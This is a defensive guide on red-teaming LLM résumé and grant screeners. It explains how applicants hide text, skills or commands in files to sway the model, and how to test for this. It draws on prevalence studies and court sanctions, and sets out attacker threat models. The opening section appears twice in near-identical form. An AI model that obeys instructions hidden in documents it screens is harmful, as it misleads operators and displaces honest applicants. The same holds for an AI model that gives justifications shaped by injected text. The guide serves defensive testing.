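# Red-Teaming an Organisation's Own LLM Screening System Before Deployment

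## How an LLM screening system works and how an applicant can influence it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that reads text and writes a reply. Many organisations now use one to make a first pass through the applications they receive. A submission is the document an applicant supplies, and a screener is the whole system that reads submissions with an LLM and scores, ranks or sorts them. The screener includes the software that opens the files, the wording of the request to the model, and the cut-off for going forward. The operator is the organisation that runs the screener and is responsible for its decisions.

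An LLM screening system judges applicants on text they wrote themselves, as human assessors do. Unlike a human assessor, the model sometimes treats a line in a résumé as an instruction from the employer.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before real attackers use them. To red-team a screener, the operator creates manipulated submissions and checks whether they get better results than they deserve.

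### Where organisations use screeners

Hiring tools are the clearest examples. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes one, available in the recruiting products JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite, that evaluates candidates automatically when they apply. It removes identifying details from the résumé, prompts an LLM to compare the rest with the job description, and returns a yes-or-no answer on whether the candidate fits, with an explanation.

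Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a research network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them. After a backlash, CRANE promised to look at every application again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported in October.

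Funders disagree about whether to use LLMs to assess applications at all. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six LLMs score 2,267 British grant applications and compared the results with the experts' scores. The best model's rankings correlated with an individual reviewer's at 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, but the reviewers' rankings correlated with each other at only 0.24. Yusuf suggests that LLM scores might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The European Research Council, however, in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbids reviewers to let an AI system assess a proposal's merit or summarise it as a substitute for reading it.

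The same situation arises wherever people write the material they are assessed on. Researchers write the manuscripts that peer reviewers judge, students write their admissions essays, and bidders for a contract write their tenders. If an LLM reads any of these for the assessor, the writer can address the model through the text.

### The file and the text inside it

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of how to design and audit a résumé screener, uses the example of a job as a backend software engineer. The job requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. Suppose an applicant who has everything except SQL sends in a résumé.

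The applicant controls everything in the résumé file, including the words, layout, fonts, colours and metadata (descriptive fields stored with the file that few readers ever open). The applicant has no control over the later screening steps and usually cannot see them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ, assumes an attacker who knows that employers screen automatically but knows neither the prompt nor the software.

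Next, a parser extracts the text from the file. In a text-based screener, the model receives only this text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. This is because a PDF is, roughly, a list of instructions for drawing characters at given positions, sizes and colours. A viewer follows those instructions to display the page, while a simple parser collects the characters and ignores how they would look. The model can therefore receive text that a person would not see because it matches its background, is too small to notice, lies off the page or is hidden behind something else. Web-format documents can also contain unseen text, since their comments and metadata do not show on the page.

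The extracted text can differ from the visible page for innocent reasons. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text and manually checked 100 résumés that only the rule-based one had flagged. Forty were false alarms, typically caused by decorative lettering, scraps of watermark left by conversion tools, or oddly formatted headers and footers. Text that a person can see may also be missing from the extraction, as when a résumé is a scanned image and the parser cannot read images. According to Jobvite's *Talent Fit* page, the tool can handle a PDF résumé if it is a text PDF. Greenhouse, another maker of recruiting software, labels a résumé "Needs manual review" when formatting problems stop its Talent Matching tool from analysing it. A difference between the page and the extracted text therefore justifies opening the file, but is weak grounds for accusing the applicant.

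### The prompt, and why a model may obey a résumé

The screener now assembles a prompt, the text it will send to the model, from the operator's instructions (compare this candidate with the job, disregard age and race), the criteria and the extracted résumé. The simplest design joins them together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts with a naive résumé assistant that does this, combining the user's prompt, the job requirements and the raw résumés into a single input.

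The model receives the operator's instructions and the résumé as one continuous run of text. Developers train LLMs to follow instructions in ordinary language, and both the operator's instructions and the résumé are in ordinary language. The model therefore has to work out from context where the operator's words stop and the applicant's begin, and which of them to act on. It often gets this right, but when it doesn't, it acts on the applicant's sentence as though the operator had written it.

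Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, states the condition formally. Let *I* be the part of the prompt that holds trusted instructions. An injection needs some piece of text *t* such that

*t* ⊆ candidate text and *t* ⊆ *I*,

that is, something the candidate wrote must end up where the instructions live. In the naive prompt nothing divides the two regions, so every line of the résumé qualifies. An operator can try to restore the division by channel separation, which keeps applicants' text apart as material to judge, though the model still has to respect the boundary.

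This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material an LLM will process so that the text changes what the LLM does or concludes. It is "indirect" because the operator's own software delivers the text, and the applicant never converses with the model. In jailbreaking, the better-known attack, a user tries to make a model produce content that its developer has forbidden. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* that the résumé attacker instead wants to change a decision.

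Roy and colleagues treat the problem as one of authority, which I think is the more useful view once several people can give the screener instructions.

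## How an LLM screening system works and how an applicant can influence it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that reads text and writes text in reply. Many organisations now use one to make a first pass through the applications they receive. A submission is the document an applicant supplies. A screener is the system that reads submissions with an LLM and scores, ranks or sorts them. It includes the model, the software that opens the files, the wording of the request to the model, and the cut-off for going forward. The operator is the organisation that runs the screener and is responsible for its decisions.

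Applicants write the text that the model uses to judge them, and the model sometimes mistakes a line in a résumé for an instruction from the organisation. Human assessors also judge applicants on text the applicants wrote, but they are unlikely to make this mistake.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before real attackers use them. To red-team a screener, the operator creates manipulated submissions and checks whether they get better results than they deserve.

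### Where organisations use screeners

Hiring offers the clearest examples. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool in the recruiting products JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite that automatically evaluates candidates when they apply. The tool strips identifying details from the résumé, prompts an LLM to compare the rest with the job description, and returns a yes-or-no verdict on fit, with an explanation.

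CRANE, a research network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). In October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after a backlash, CRANE had promised to reassess every application.

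Whether funders should use LLMs to screen applications at all is disputed. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six LLMs' scores for 2,267 British grant applications with the experts' scores. The best model's rankings correlated with an individual reviewer's at 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while the reviewers correlated with each other at only 0.24. Members of the final funding panels agreed more with each other (0.38) but less with the model (0.14). Yusuf suggests that LLM scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, but not replace the panel. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to let an AI system assess a proposal's merit or summarise it as a substitute for reading it.

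The same situation arises wherever people are assessed on documents they write themselves. Researchers write the manuscripts they submit for peer review, students write their admissions essays, and bidders for a contract write their tenders. If an LLM reads any of these for the assessor, the writer controls part of the model's input.

### The file and the text inside it

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of how to design and audit a résumé screener, uses a backend software engineering job as an example. The job requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. Suppose an applicant sends in a résumé that meets every requirement except SQL.

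The applicant controls everything in the résumé file, including the words, layout, fonts, colours and metadata (descriptive fields that few readers open). The later steps are outside the applicant's control and usually hidden from them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 200,000 real résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. It assumes an attacker who knows that employers screen automatically but does not know the prompt or the software.

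Next, a parser extracts the text from the file. In a text-based screener, the model receives only this extracted text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. A PDF is roughly a list of instructions for drawing characters at given positions, sizes and colours. A viewer follows these instructions to display the page, but a simple parser collects the characters and ignores how they would look. The model can therefore receive text that a person would not see because it matches its background, is too small to notice, lies off the page or is hidden behind something else. The same can happen with web-format documents, whose comments and metadata do not show on the page.

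A difference between the page and the extracted text is worth opening the file to check, but it is a poor reason to accuse anyone, because it has many innocent causes. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text and checked by hand 100 résumés that only the rule-based one had flagged. Forty were false alarms, typically caused by decorative lettering, watermark fragments from conversion tools, or oddly formatted headers and footers. Text that a person can see may also be missing from the extraction, as when a résumé is scanned and the parser cannot read images. According to Jobvite's *Talent Fit* help page, the tool works with a PDF résumé only if it is a text PDF. Greenhouse, another maker of recruiting software, labels a candidate "Needs manual review" when formatting problems stop its Talent Matching tool from analysing the résumé.

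### The prompt, and why a model may obey a résumé

The screener now assembles a prompt, the text it will send to the model, from the operator's instructions (compare this candidate with the job, disregard age and race), the criteria and the extracted résumé. The simplest design joins them together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) uses this as its naive starting point for a résumé assistant, with the user's prompt, the job requirements and the raw résumés in a single input.

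The model receives the operator's instructions and the résumé as one continuous run of text, so it has to infer from context where the operator's words end and the applicant's begin. It also has to infer which of them to act on, because developers train LLMs to follow instructions in ordinary language and both are written that way. When it gets this wrong, it acts on the applicant's sentence as though the operator had written it.

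Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, states the condition formally. Let *I* be the part of the prompt that holds trusted instructions. An injection needs some piece of text *t* such that

*t* ⊆ candidate text and *t* ⊆ *I*,

that is, something the candidate wrote must end up where the instructions live. In the naive prompt nothing divides the two regions, so every line of the résumé qualifies. An operator can try to restore the division by channel separation, which keeps applicants' text apart as material to judge, though the model still has to respect the boundary.

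This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material an LLM will process so that it changes what the LLM does or concludes. It is "indirect" because the applicant never converses with the model, and the operator's own software delivers the text. In jailbreaking, the better-known attack, a user coaxes a model into producing content that its developer has forbidden. The résumé attacker instead wants to change a decision, as Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*.

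Roy and colleagues treat the problem as one of authority, which is more useful when several people can give the screener instructions. An HR administrator may have the right to waive the SQL requirement for a promising candidate, but an ordinary recruiter may not, and a candidate certainly does not. All three could make the request in the same words, so the wording doesn't prove who made it.

### From the model's answer to a decision

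An applicant's possible gain depends on the form of answer the operator requests from the model. Roy and colleagues tested six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. To reverse a yes-or-no verdict, an attacker has to change only one word of the model's answer. In a ranking, any applicant who moves up also moves someone else down. Applicants can't control some influences, such as the order in which the model sees the résumés. All four models in the study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second.

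Some systems use the LLM for only part of the screening. According to PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement*, the LLM in its product only extracts skills from the résumé and matches them to the skills the job needs. A fixed formula then computes the score and sorts candidates into five classes, from "Excellent Match" to "Not a Match". A hidden instruction to award the top class has little effect because the LLM does not assign classes. However, the formula would still count a hidden mention of SQL if the parser picked it up and the LLM accepted it as evidence of the skill.

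The operator then sets a cut-off score. For each of their four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced the model's own shortlisting decisions, and found values from 53 to 73, so a given score does not mean the same thing from one model to the next. Even within one model, the score may not determine the verdict. For the backend job, MiniMax-M3 gave the complete résumé an average of 72.0 and a version without three required qualifications 59.5, yet when asked for a plain verdict it shortlisted both every time. An operator with a cut-off of 65 would reject the weaker résumé, which would need fewer than six extra points to pass. The stronger résumé would already pass, so its applicant would gain nothing from a trick.

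A human may read the result as the last step. Greenhouse states that its tool rejects nobody automatically and that recruiters and hiring managers make every decision. This review protects the operator only against problems the reader can see. The reader sees the page, where concealed text does not appear, and may also see the model's explanation, which the same text may have influenced. In tests of unauthorised requests from insiders and from résumés, Roy and colleagues counted 93 decisions that went the attacker's way. In all 93, the model's justification gained a new fault, such as listing an unmet requirement as met. A reader could catch this by checking the explanation against the résumé, but one who trusts the explanation will be reassured by it. A recruiter who filters the list to show only matches, as Jobvite's software allows, will not see an honest candidate who dropped off it.

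### Three kinds of manipulation

Our applicant without SQL has three dishonest ways to deal with the gap.

In instruction injection, an applicant adds text telling the model what to decide. For example, a résumé might include a line asking the model to shortlist the candidate.

In data injection, an applicant hides content, such as skills or experience, for the system to count as evidence, without including any command. For example, the applicant adds SQL to a hidden list of skills that the parser can still read.

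Criteria manipulation is injected text that misstates the standard the screener uses to judge the submission. For example, a résumé might include a note that the job no longer requires SQL.

Most research on prompt injection has concerned commands, but more than 90% of the manipulated résumés that Zhang and colleagues found relied on data injection alone. Barach's condition does not really cover this case. A hidden skill can work without entering the instruction region, because the operator has asked the model to look for skills and count them. Data injection could therefore still mislead a model that never followed instructions in a résumé.

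Criteria manipulation comes from Mu and colleagues, who call it job manipulation. It lowers the standard that the applicant has to meet. It is easy to confuse with a trick that Zhang and colleagues list under data injection, in which applicants copy the job advertisement's requirements into hidden text so that they appear to meet the existing standard. A real attack can combine these methods. The text that Mu and colleagues used to test job manipulation also contained lines dictating the verdict, so their results for it measure the combined effect of false criteria and plain commands.

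### Self-promotion and open lies

Applicants are expected to praise themselves, so a definition of manipulation that doesn't allow for this will catch many honest people. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) define prompt injection as subtle self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but aims to influence the model. They compared a sentence of pure praise with a command to rank the candidate first, each in a pool of ten equally qualified résumés. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the praise raised the candidate by 4.2 places on average and the command by 4.1. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the praise raised the candidate by 0.6 places and the command by 2.4.

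So we cannot tell from the size of the effect which sentence was illegitimate. We can judge this better by asking whether a human reader can see the text, and whether it describes the applicant or tries to direct the assessment. Visible self-praise in a cover letter is honest self-promotion even if it changes the score. In that case the fault lies with the screener for rewarding adjectives, and the operator should want to know about it. The same praise in invisible type is manipulation. A command to the screener is instruction injection whether or not a human reader can see it.

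An applicant may also write "SQL" in the visible list of skills without knowing any. This lie may well fool the screener, but it would fool a human reader in the same way. Barach sets such claims aside as a problem of truthfulness. The usual checks still apply, since an interviewer can ask about SQL and a former employer can deny that the applicant ever used it. A skill hidden from human readers escapes these checks, so it counts as data injection even when the applicant really has it.

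## Why test for manipulation before deployment

The fact that an applicant could manipulate a screener does not by itself give the operator a reason to pay for tests. The case for testing before release needs four further claims:

1. Applicants do attempt manipulation.
2. An operator cannot tell from a model's reputation whether a screener built on it is vulnerable.
3. A successful attempt usually goes unnoticed and takes a place from someone else.
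4. Problems are cheaper to find, and do less harm, before the screener judges real people.

All four are open to challenge. An operator would have little to test for if its applicants never cheated, and if its screener flagged every trick, it could wait for those alerts instead of testing in advance.

### How many résumés contain hidden text

The best evidence that applicants try to manipulate screening comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined 196,682 résumés from two sources at hireEZ: a product that matches applicants to jobs, and applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications. One of the study's two detectors flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%, for hidden text that looked like an attempt to influence screening.

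| | Matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injection, share of flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injection, share of flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Instruction injection, share of all résumés | about 0.1% | about 0.04% |

The bottom row is the flagged rate multiplied by the share of instruction injections (9.5% of 1.19%, and 4.3% of 0.91%). At these rates, a company with 1,000 applicants could expect around ten résumés with hidden text, of which about one at most would contain an explicit command. The others would use data injection, most often a hidden list of skills.

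Zhang and colleagues estimate from manual checks that 86% of this detector's flags were correct. If that held for both sources, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés were flagged correctly, or 0.9% of all résumés.

The detectors may also have missed some. To find out, the researchers took 100 résumés at random from the 61,151 that neither detector had flagged, and found hidden text in none. They conclude that misses are probably rare and treat their 1% as a lower bound. But a clean sample of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fraction *p* of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be

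(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰,

which drops to 5% only when *p* reaches nearly 3%. The audit therefore leaves room for about 1,800 missed résumés, against some 720 true finds in the same group. The real rate in that group could be about 1.2%, if the detectors missed nothing, or as high as 4%.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues stress a noticeable increase in the practice over the past one to two years, but their half-yearly rates from the tracking systems rose only temporarily. The flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from the second half of 2019 to the second half of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, roughly where it had started. The matching product's rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

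The number of manipulated résumés grew because the total number of résumés grew. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the research, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, which appears to be a rise in the count. Since the rate fell by a third, this would mean that the product was receiving about ten times as many résumés at the end of the period as at the beginning. An operator needs the count to estimate how many suspicious files staff will have to open, and the rate to judge how likely any one applicant is to cheat. The falling rate does not support claims of an explosion in cheating.

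Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection raised the rate in 2024 and that fear of getting caught then lowered it. They did not test either explanation. Fewer detections could also mean that applicants have become better at hiding text.

Some of this behaviour predates LLM screening. The researchers found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, when the likely target was keyword search. An operator who replaces a keyword filter with an LLM still receives résumés with skills lists meant for the old filter. Commands may be increasing, since they make up a larger share of the flags in the more recent data. However, the two collections differ in source as well as age, so comparing them cannot confirm an increase.

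These applicants may not all have intended to cheat. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Intent matters a great deal when an operator decides how to treat an applicant, but it matters less when deciding whether to test, because the screener receives the same text either way.

### Manuscripts and court filings

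People have also tried this outside hiring. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found, by searching for typical phrases. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

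All 18 contained commands, which are rare in résumés. The search method explains at least part of this difference, because a search for phrases that order a good review will not find a hidden paragraph of invented results. Lin also regards the count as a minimum. An author could hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so the search could find only prompts left in the public version. This matters to funders because the people who write manuscripts also write grant proposals.

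Some authors defended the hidden prompts as a trap for reviewers who were breaking a ban on AI. Lin finds this hard to believe. A real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by requesting a review of some other paper, but these prompts all asked for praise.

A litigant in Connecticut offered a similar defence in August 2026. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the litigant hid text in court filings telling any AI model to agree with them, and later called this an "audit" of the court's systems. Unlike in red-teaming, the court had not agreed to be audited. The judge also said the court does not use AI to process documents, so there was no such system to audit. The judge took away the litigant's right to file electronically, which *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (SC Media, 2026) describes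 as probably the first sanction of its kind in the United States.

Brazil has had several cases. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of a claim worth about R$842,500 for hidden text in the statement of claim. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling the country's first public precedent.

Sources differ on which AI system the lawyers were trying to manipulate. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) describes an attempt on Galileu, an AI system that the labour court uses. But according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the text was an instruction for any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. Judges do not prepare the defence, so the lawyers may have been targeting the other side's software.

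A labour court in Bahia later sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (OECD, 2026). In September, two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026). *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 over hidden commands. By November, another high court, the Superior Court of Justice, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026).

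Job seekers are not the only people tempted to try manipulation. Lawyers have tried it in court filings, even though they risked their professional licences. The numbers from court filings should not be applied to job applications, however.

These attempts are crude. Zhang and colleagues found that about 60% of the résumés with commands combined several well-known tricks and 28% used a plain request. None used the machine-optimised strings of characters that feature in academic attacks. Lin noticed that many of the manuscript prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Chen told Kingery that TikTok and YouTube videos teach the method and that free templates generate the text.

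But crude attempts are harmless only if they fail, and the operator does not know whether they fail until someone tries them on the screener. Copying can multiply the harm, because a template from a popular video that works once will probably work for many of the applicants who downloaded it. Since the most common attacks are crude, testers can reproduce them without any special skill.

### Why a model's reputation is not enough

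A good recent model will not necessarily ignore such tricks, because newer models are not always safer. In the tests by Baxi and colleagues, the command to rank the candidate first worked better on DeepSeek-V3.2 than on the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and screeners may have improved overall. Neil Gong, a co-author of the résumé study, told Kingery that the attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, which implies that they are less effective now.

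Resistance to commands would also not protect a model against data injection, the more common kind of manipulation. The parser determines whether hidden text reaches the model at all, and using a better model doesn't change the parser.

The operator's prompt also affects whether manipulation works. In an informal test, Lin found that hidden prompts did not alter the model's output when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Someone who asked the same model for a general assessment might have got a different result. A model's reputation is based on other people's prompts and documents, which may have little in common with the operator's.

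The same difficulty limits what a vendor's tests can prove, but an operator should still ask about them. The law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* advises employers to find out how a vendor detects and defends against injections, including hidden text and text inside images. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, goes further in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026). It recommends that courts write minimum safeguards into their contracts for AI systems, such as safe extraction of text from PDFs and records that link each answer to its source.

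However, a vendor's results apply to the settings the vendor tested, and the operator often chooses the criteria and the cut-off. The same attack can therefore matter for one customer and not for another. The weaker résumé in the backend engineering example needed about six extra points to pass a cut-off of 65, so a hidden line worth that much would get the applicant through. With a cut-off of 55, the applicant would pass without it. Mintz therefore advises employers to test their screening tools regularly as well as questioning the vendor.

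Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of the hidden text in the résumés they studied worked. They had no record of the employers' decisions, and they avoided live screening systems so as not to harm applicants or disrupt the service. Other outside researchers would struggle to fill this gap, because measuring the effect on a real employer's screener would mean submitting manipulated résumés, deceiving the recruiter, and perhaps pushing real candidates down the list.

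The operator can avoid all of that because it has the actual criteria and cut-off, and it can run invented résumés through a copy of the system with nobody's job at stake. Nobody else can readily run such a test, though if the vendor controls the prompt and the parser, the operator and vendor can run it together.

### Who notices, and who loses

Some attacks on AI systems are easy to recognise from the output, such as those that make a model reveal a password, which a filter can look for. The CNJ contrasts these with attacks on the model's judgement, which may leave no obvious sign in the final answer. Its example is a case summary that reads as impartial although a hidden instruction has shaped it. Manipulation is often even harder to spot in a screener's output, because a score of 78 looks the same whether or not the applicant deserved it.

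The faulty justifications that Roy and colleagues found would give a careful reader a clue to the manipulation, but those tests concerned unauthorised requests. With data injection, the model may accurately report that the file mentions SQL, and only someone who checks the visible page will find that the word is not there.

The courts caught the manipulation partly by luck. In Connecticut, Koebler reports, someone at the court noticed that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others. In Bahia, the court's software caught the prompt. These cases show that manipulation can be detected, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds unnoticed, since an undetected attempt would not have reached the newspapers.

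When places are limited, a successful attempt also takes a place from another applicant. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the screener shortlists 20, and ten résumés contain hidden text, in line with the 1% rate. If the hidden text gets five applicants onto the shortlist who would otherwise have missed it, five honest applicants lose their places. Manipulated résumés then make up 1% of the applications but at least a quarter of the shortlist. The figure of five is invented, since nobody knows how often manipulation succeeds against a given screener before testing it. But a low rate of attempts is poor reassurance, because the attempts that succeed are concentrated in the shortlist.

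If the operator passes everyone above a fixed score, nobody loses a place to another applicant at that stage. Those who pass still compete later, when there are more of them than the recruiter has interview slots.

Mintz calls meaningful human review the single most important safeguard, and many operators will question the need for testing because a person reads the shortlist anyway. The CNJ also gives human review a central role but considers it insufficient alone. It warns that review can become a formality without logs, sources for each claim and marks on suspicious passages, especially where volumes are high.

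A recruiter who carefully reviews a shortlist can reject an unqualified applicant who got onto it, but won't see the qualified applicant who lost that place. To find that person, the recruiter would have to go back through the rejections, and would first need a reason to suspect that something had gone wrong.

### Before release or after

An operator that waits for manipulation to turn up after launch will have poor evidence of it. When a real résumé with hidden text gets a high score, the operator does not know what score it would have received without the text, and the honest applicants who lost out do not know they have reason to complain. In a test, the operator creates both the clean and attacked copies, so it knows what changed between them.

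Repairs are also easier before launch, when the operator can replace the parser or rewrite the prompt without affecting anyone's application. If the operator makes the same repair during a hiring round, the screener will judge earlier and later applicants by different rules unless the operator runs the earlier ones again. After the round, some people may already have started jobs that others should have been interviewed for. CRANE's promise to reassess every proposal in its funding call was unrelated to hidden text, but it gives an idea of what reopening a completed round involves.

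The computing cost of a test can be low. Zhang and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents per résumé to have GPT-5 compare the full extracted text with images of the pages, which is probably more work than an ordinary screening request. At that price, an operator could take 50 résumés, make one clean and three attacked copies of each, and run every copy ten times for about $27. Staff time will cost far more, because someone must write the attacked copies, check that the attacks remain after parsing, and interpret the results.

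The CNJ recommends matching the effort to the risk, with most attention to systems that process external documents and produce summaries, classifications or recommendations. By that standard, a screener that can reject applicants before anyone reads their applications is a high priority for testing. Testing will not be worthwhile for some operators, such as a charity that receives 30 applications a year and would do better to read them itself.

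The CNJ warns that overly short tests can create a false sense of security, and recommends varied scenarios, attacks that adapt to the system, and repeated rounds of testing. It wants auditors to test the path a document takes to the model as well as the model itself. Suppose an operator pastes one famous command into a chat window, sees the model ignore it, and declares the screener safe. The operator has tested neither the parser nor the most common kind of manipulation, and may be worse off than with no test at all, because staff who believe the screener is safe have less reason to check its results.

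## Choosing the attackers and building the manipulated submissions

Before writing any manipulated submissions, testers should decide which attacker they are imitating and describe that attacker in a written threat model. For a screener, half a page can cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of tries and fear of being caught. The operator can then use the threat model to judge whether a real applicant could have carried out a successful attack.

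### What goes into the threat model

The usual goal is a better result than the applicant deserves. Mu and colleagues define success as a higher class than the screener would give the same résumé without the manipulation. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons why a researcher might hide text in a manuscript: to get a favourable review, to make the LLM refuse to review the manuscript, or to plant a sign in the review that proves the reviewer used an LLM. A weak job applicant may also prefer a refusal to a low score if the operator has a human read every application that the screener fails to score.

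Most applicants know neither the model nor the prompt, but they can guess a good deal about both. Collu and colleagues point out that someone submitting a paper can safely assume that the prompt asks for a review and that the reviewer uses a popular free chatbot. Job advertisements usually list the criteria. Testers often know far more, so they should note which details an outsider would have and use only those in attacks that imitate an outsider.

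Access covers what the attacker can change and what they can observe. Every applicant can change the whole file, but someone who gets only a rejection email three weeks later learns almost nothing. An applicant who sees a match score immediately and can upload a new version can improve an attack step by step. The operator should check what its application page reveals and how often a person can reapply, because these determine how much an attacker learns from each try and how many tries they get.

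Fear of being caught also shapes the attack. Barach treats it as a constraint that most prompt injection lacks, because a person may open the file, so the text has to reach the model without showing on the page. Some recruiters automatically reject applicants who try to trick their systems, as The Star (2025) reported, but one rejection matters little to someone sending out hundreds of applications. Researchers risk more, since the machine learning conference ICLR now classes hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. An applicant who doesn't know the text is there has no such fear. Besides templates, third-party tools may add it, as Akdemir and Levy, of the job site Indeed, note in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*.

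### Four attackers to imitate

| | Copier | Paraphraser | Prober | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | An applicant who follows advice from the internet | An applicant who rewords the advice to get past known filters | An applicant who can query the same model, or reapply | A business that optimises submissions for many clients |
| Knows | The advice and the job advertisement | Also what filters look for | Also how a model scores each version | Also which versions worked for past clients |
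| Tries | One per application | One per application | A few by reapplying, thousands on a copy of the model | Thousands, with the cost spread over clients |
| Fear of being caught | Often low | High | High | Low, since the client takes the risk |
| Evidence | Real submissions | Research only | Research only | Templates are real, optimisation is research only |

The copier is the only one of the four with a long record. Fortune (2024) described hidden white text as a trick that had been around for years. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Built In) reports that in 2024 a TikTok creator popularised pasting the whole job description into a résumé in tiny white type, and that later advice replaced the job description with a prompt. In *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, Srivastava (2026) reported that in September 2026 recruiters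 were still warning about hidden prompts.

Akdemir and Levy print 13 snippets of adversarial text from real résumés, 11 of which contain an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. In every case they found, the job seeker had used very small white type. Copied text can also be long. People Matters describes an application for a legal and compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of it. Advice to hide prompts spreads through success stories, such as that of a Reddit user who got three interviews after months without a response but couldn't know whether the hidden prompts had contributed.

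The paraphraser comes from Barach, who wrote two sets of attacks. One uses well-known phrasings, and the other rewords the same requests to avoid the phrases that Barach's detector looks for. No study of real submissions has reported an applicant deliberately rewording commands to avoid detection, but those studies would probably have missed a careful one. Lin searched manuscripts for typical phrases, and Zhang and colleagues searched résumés for concealed text, so neither search would have found a reworded command in plain view.

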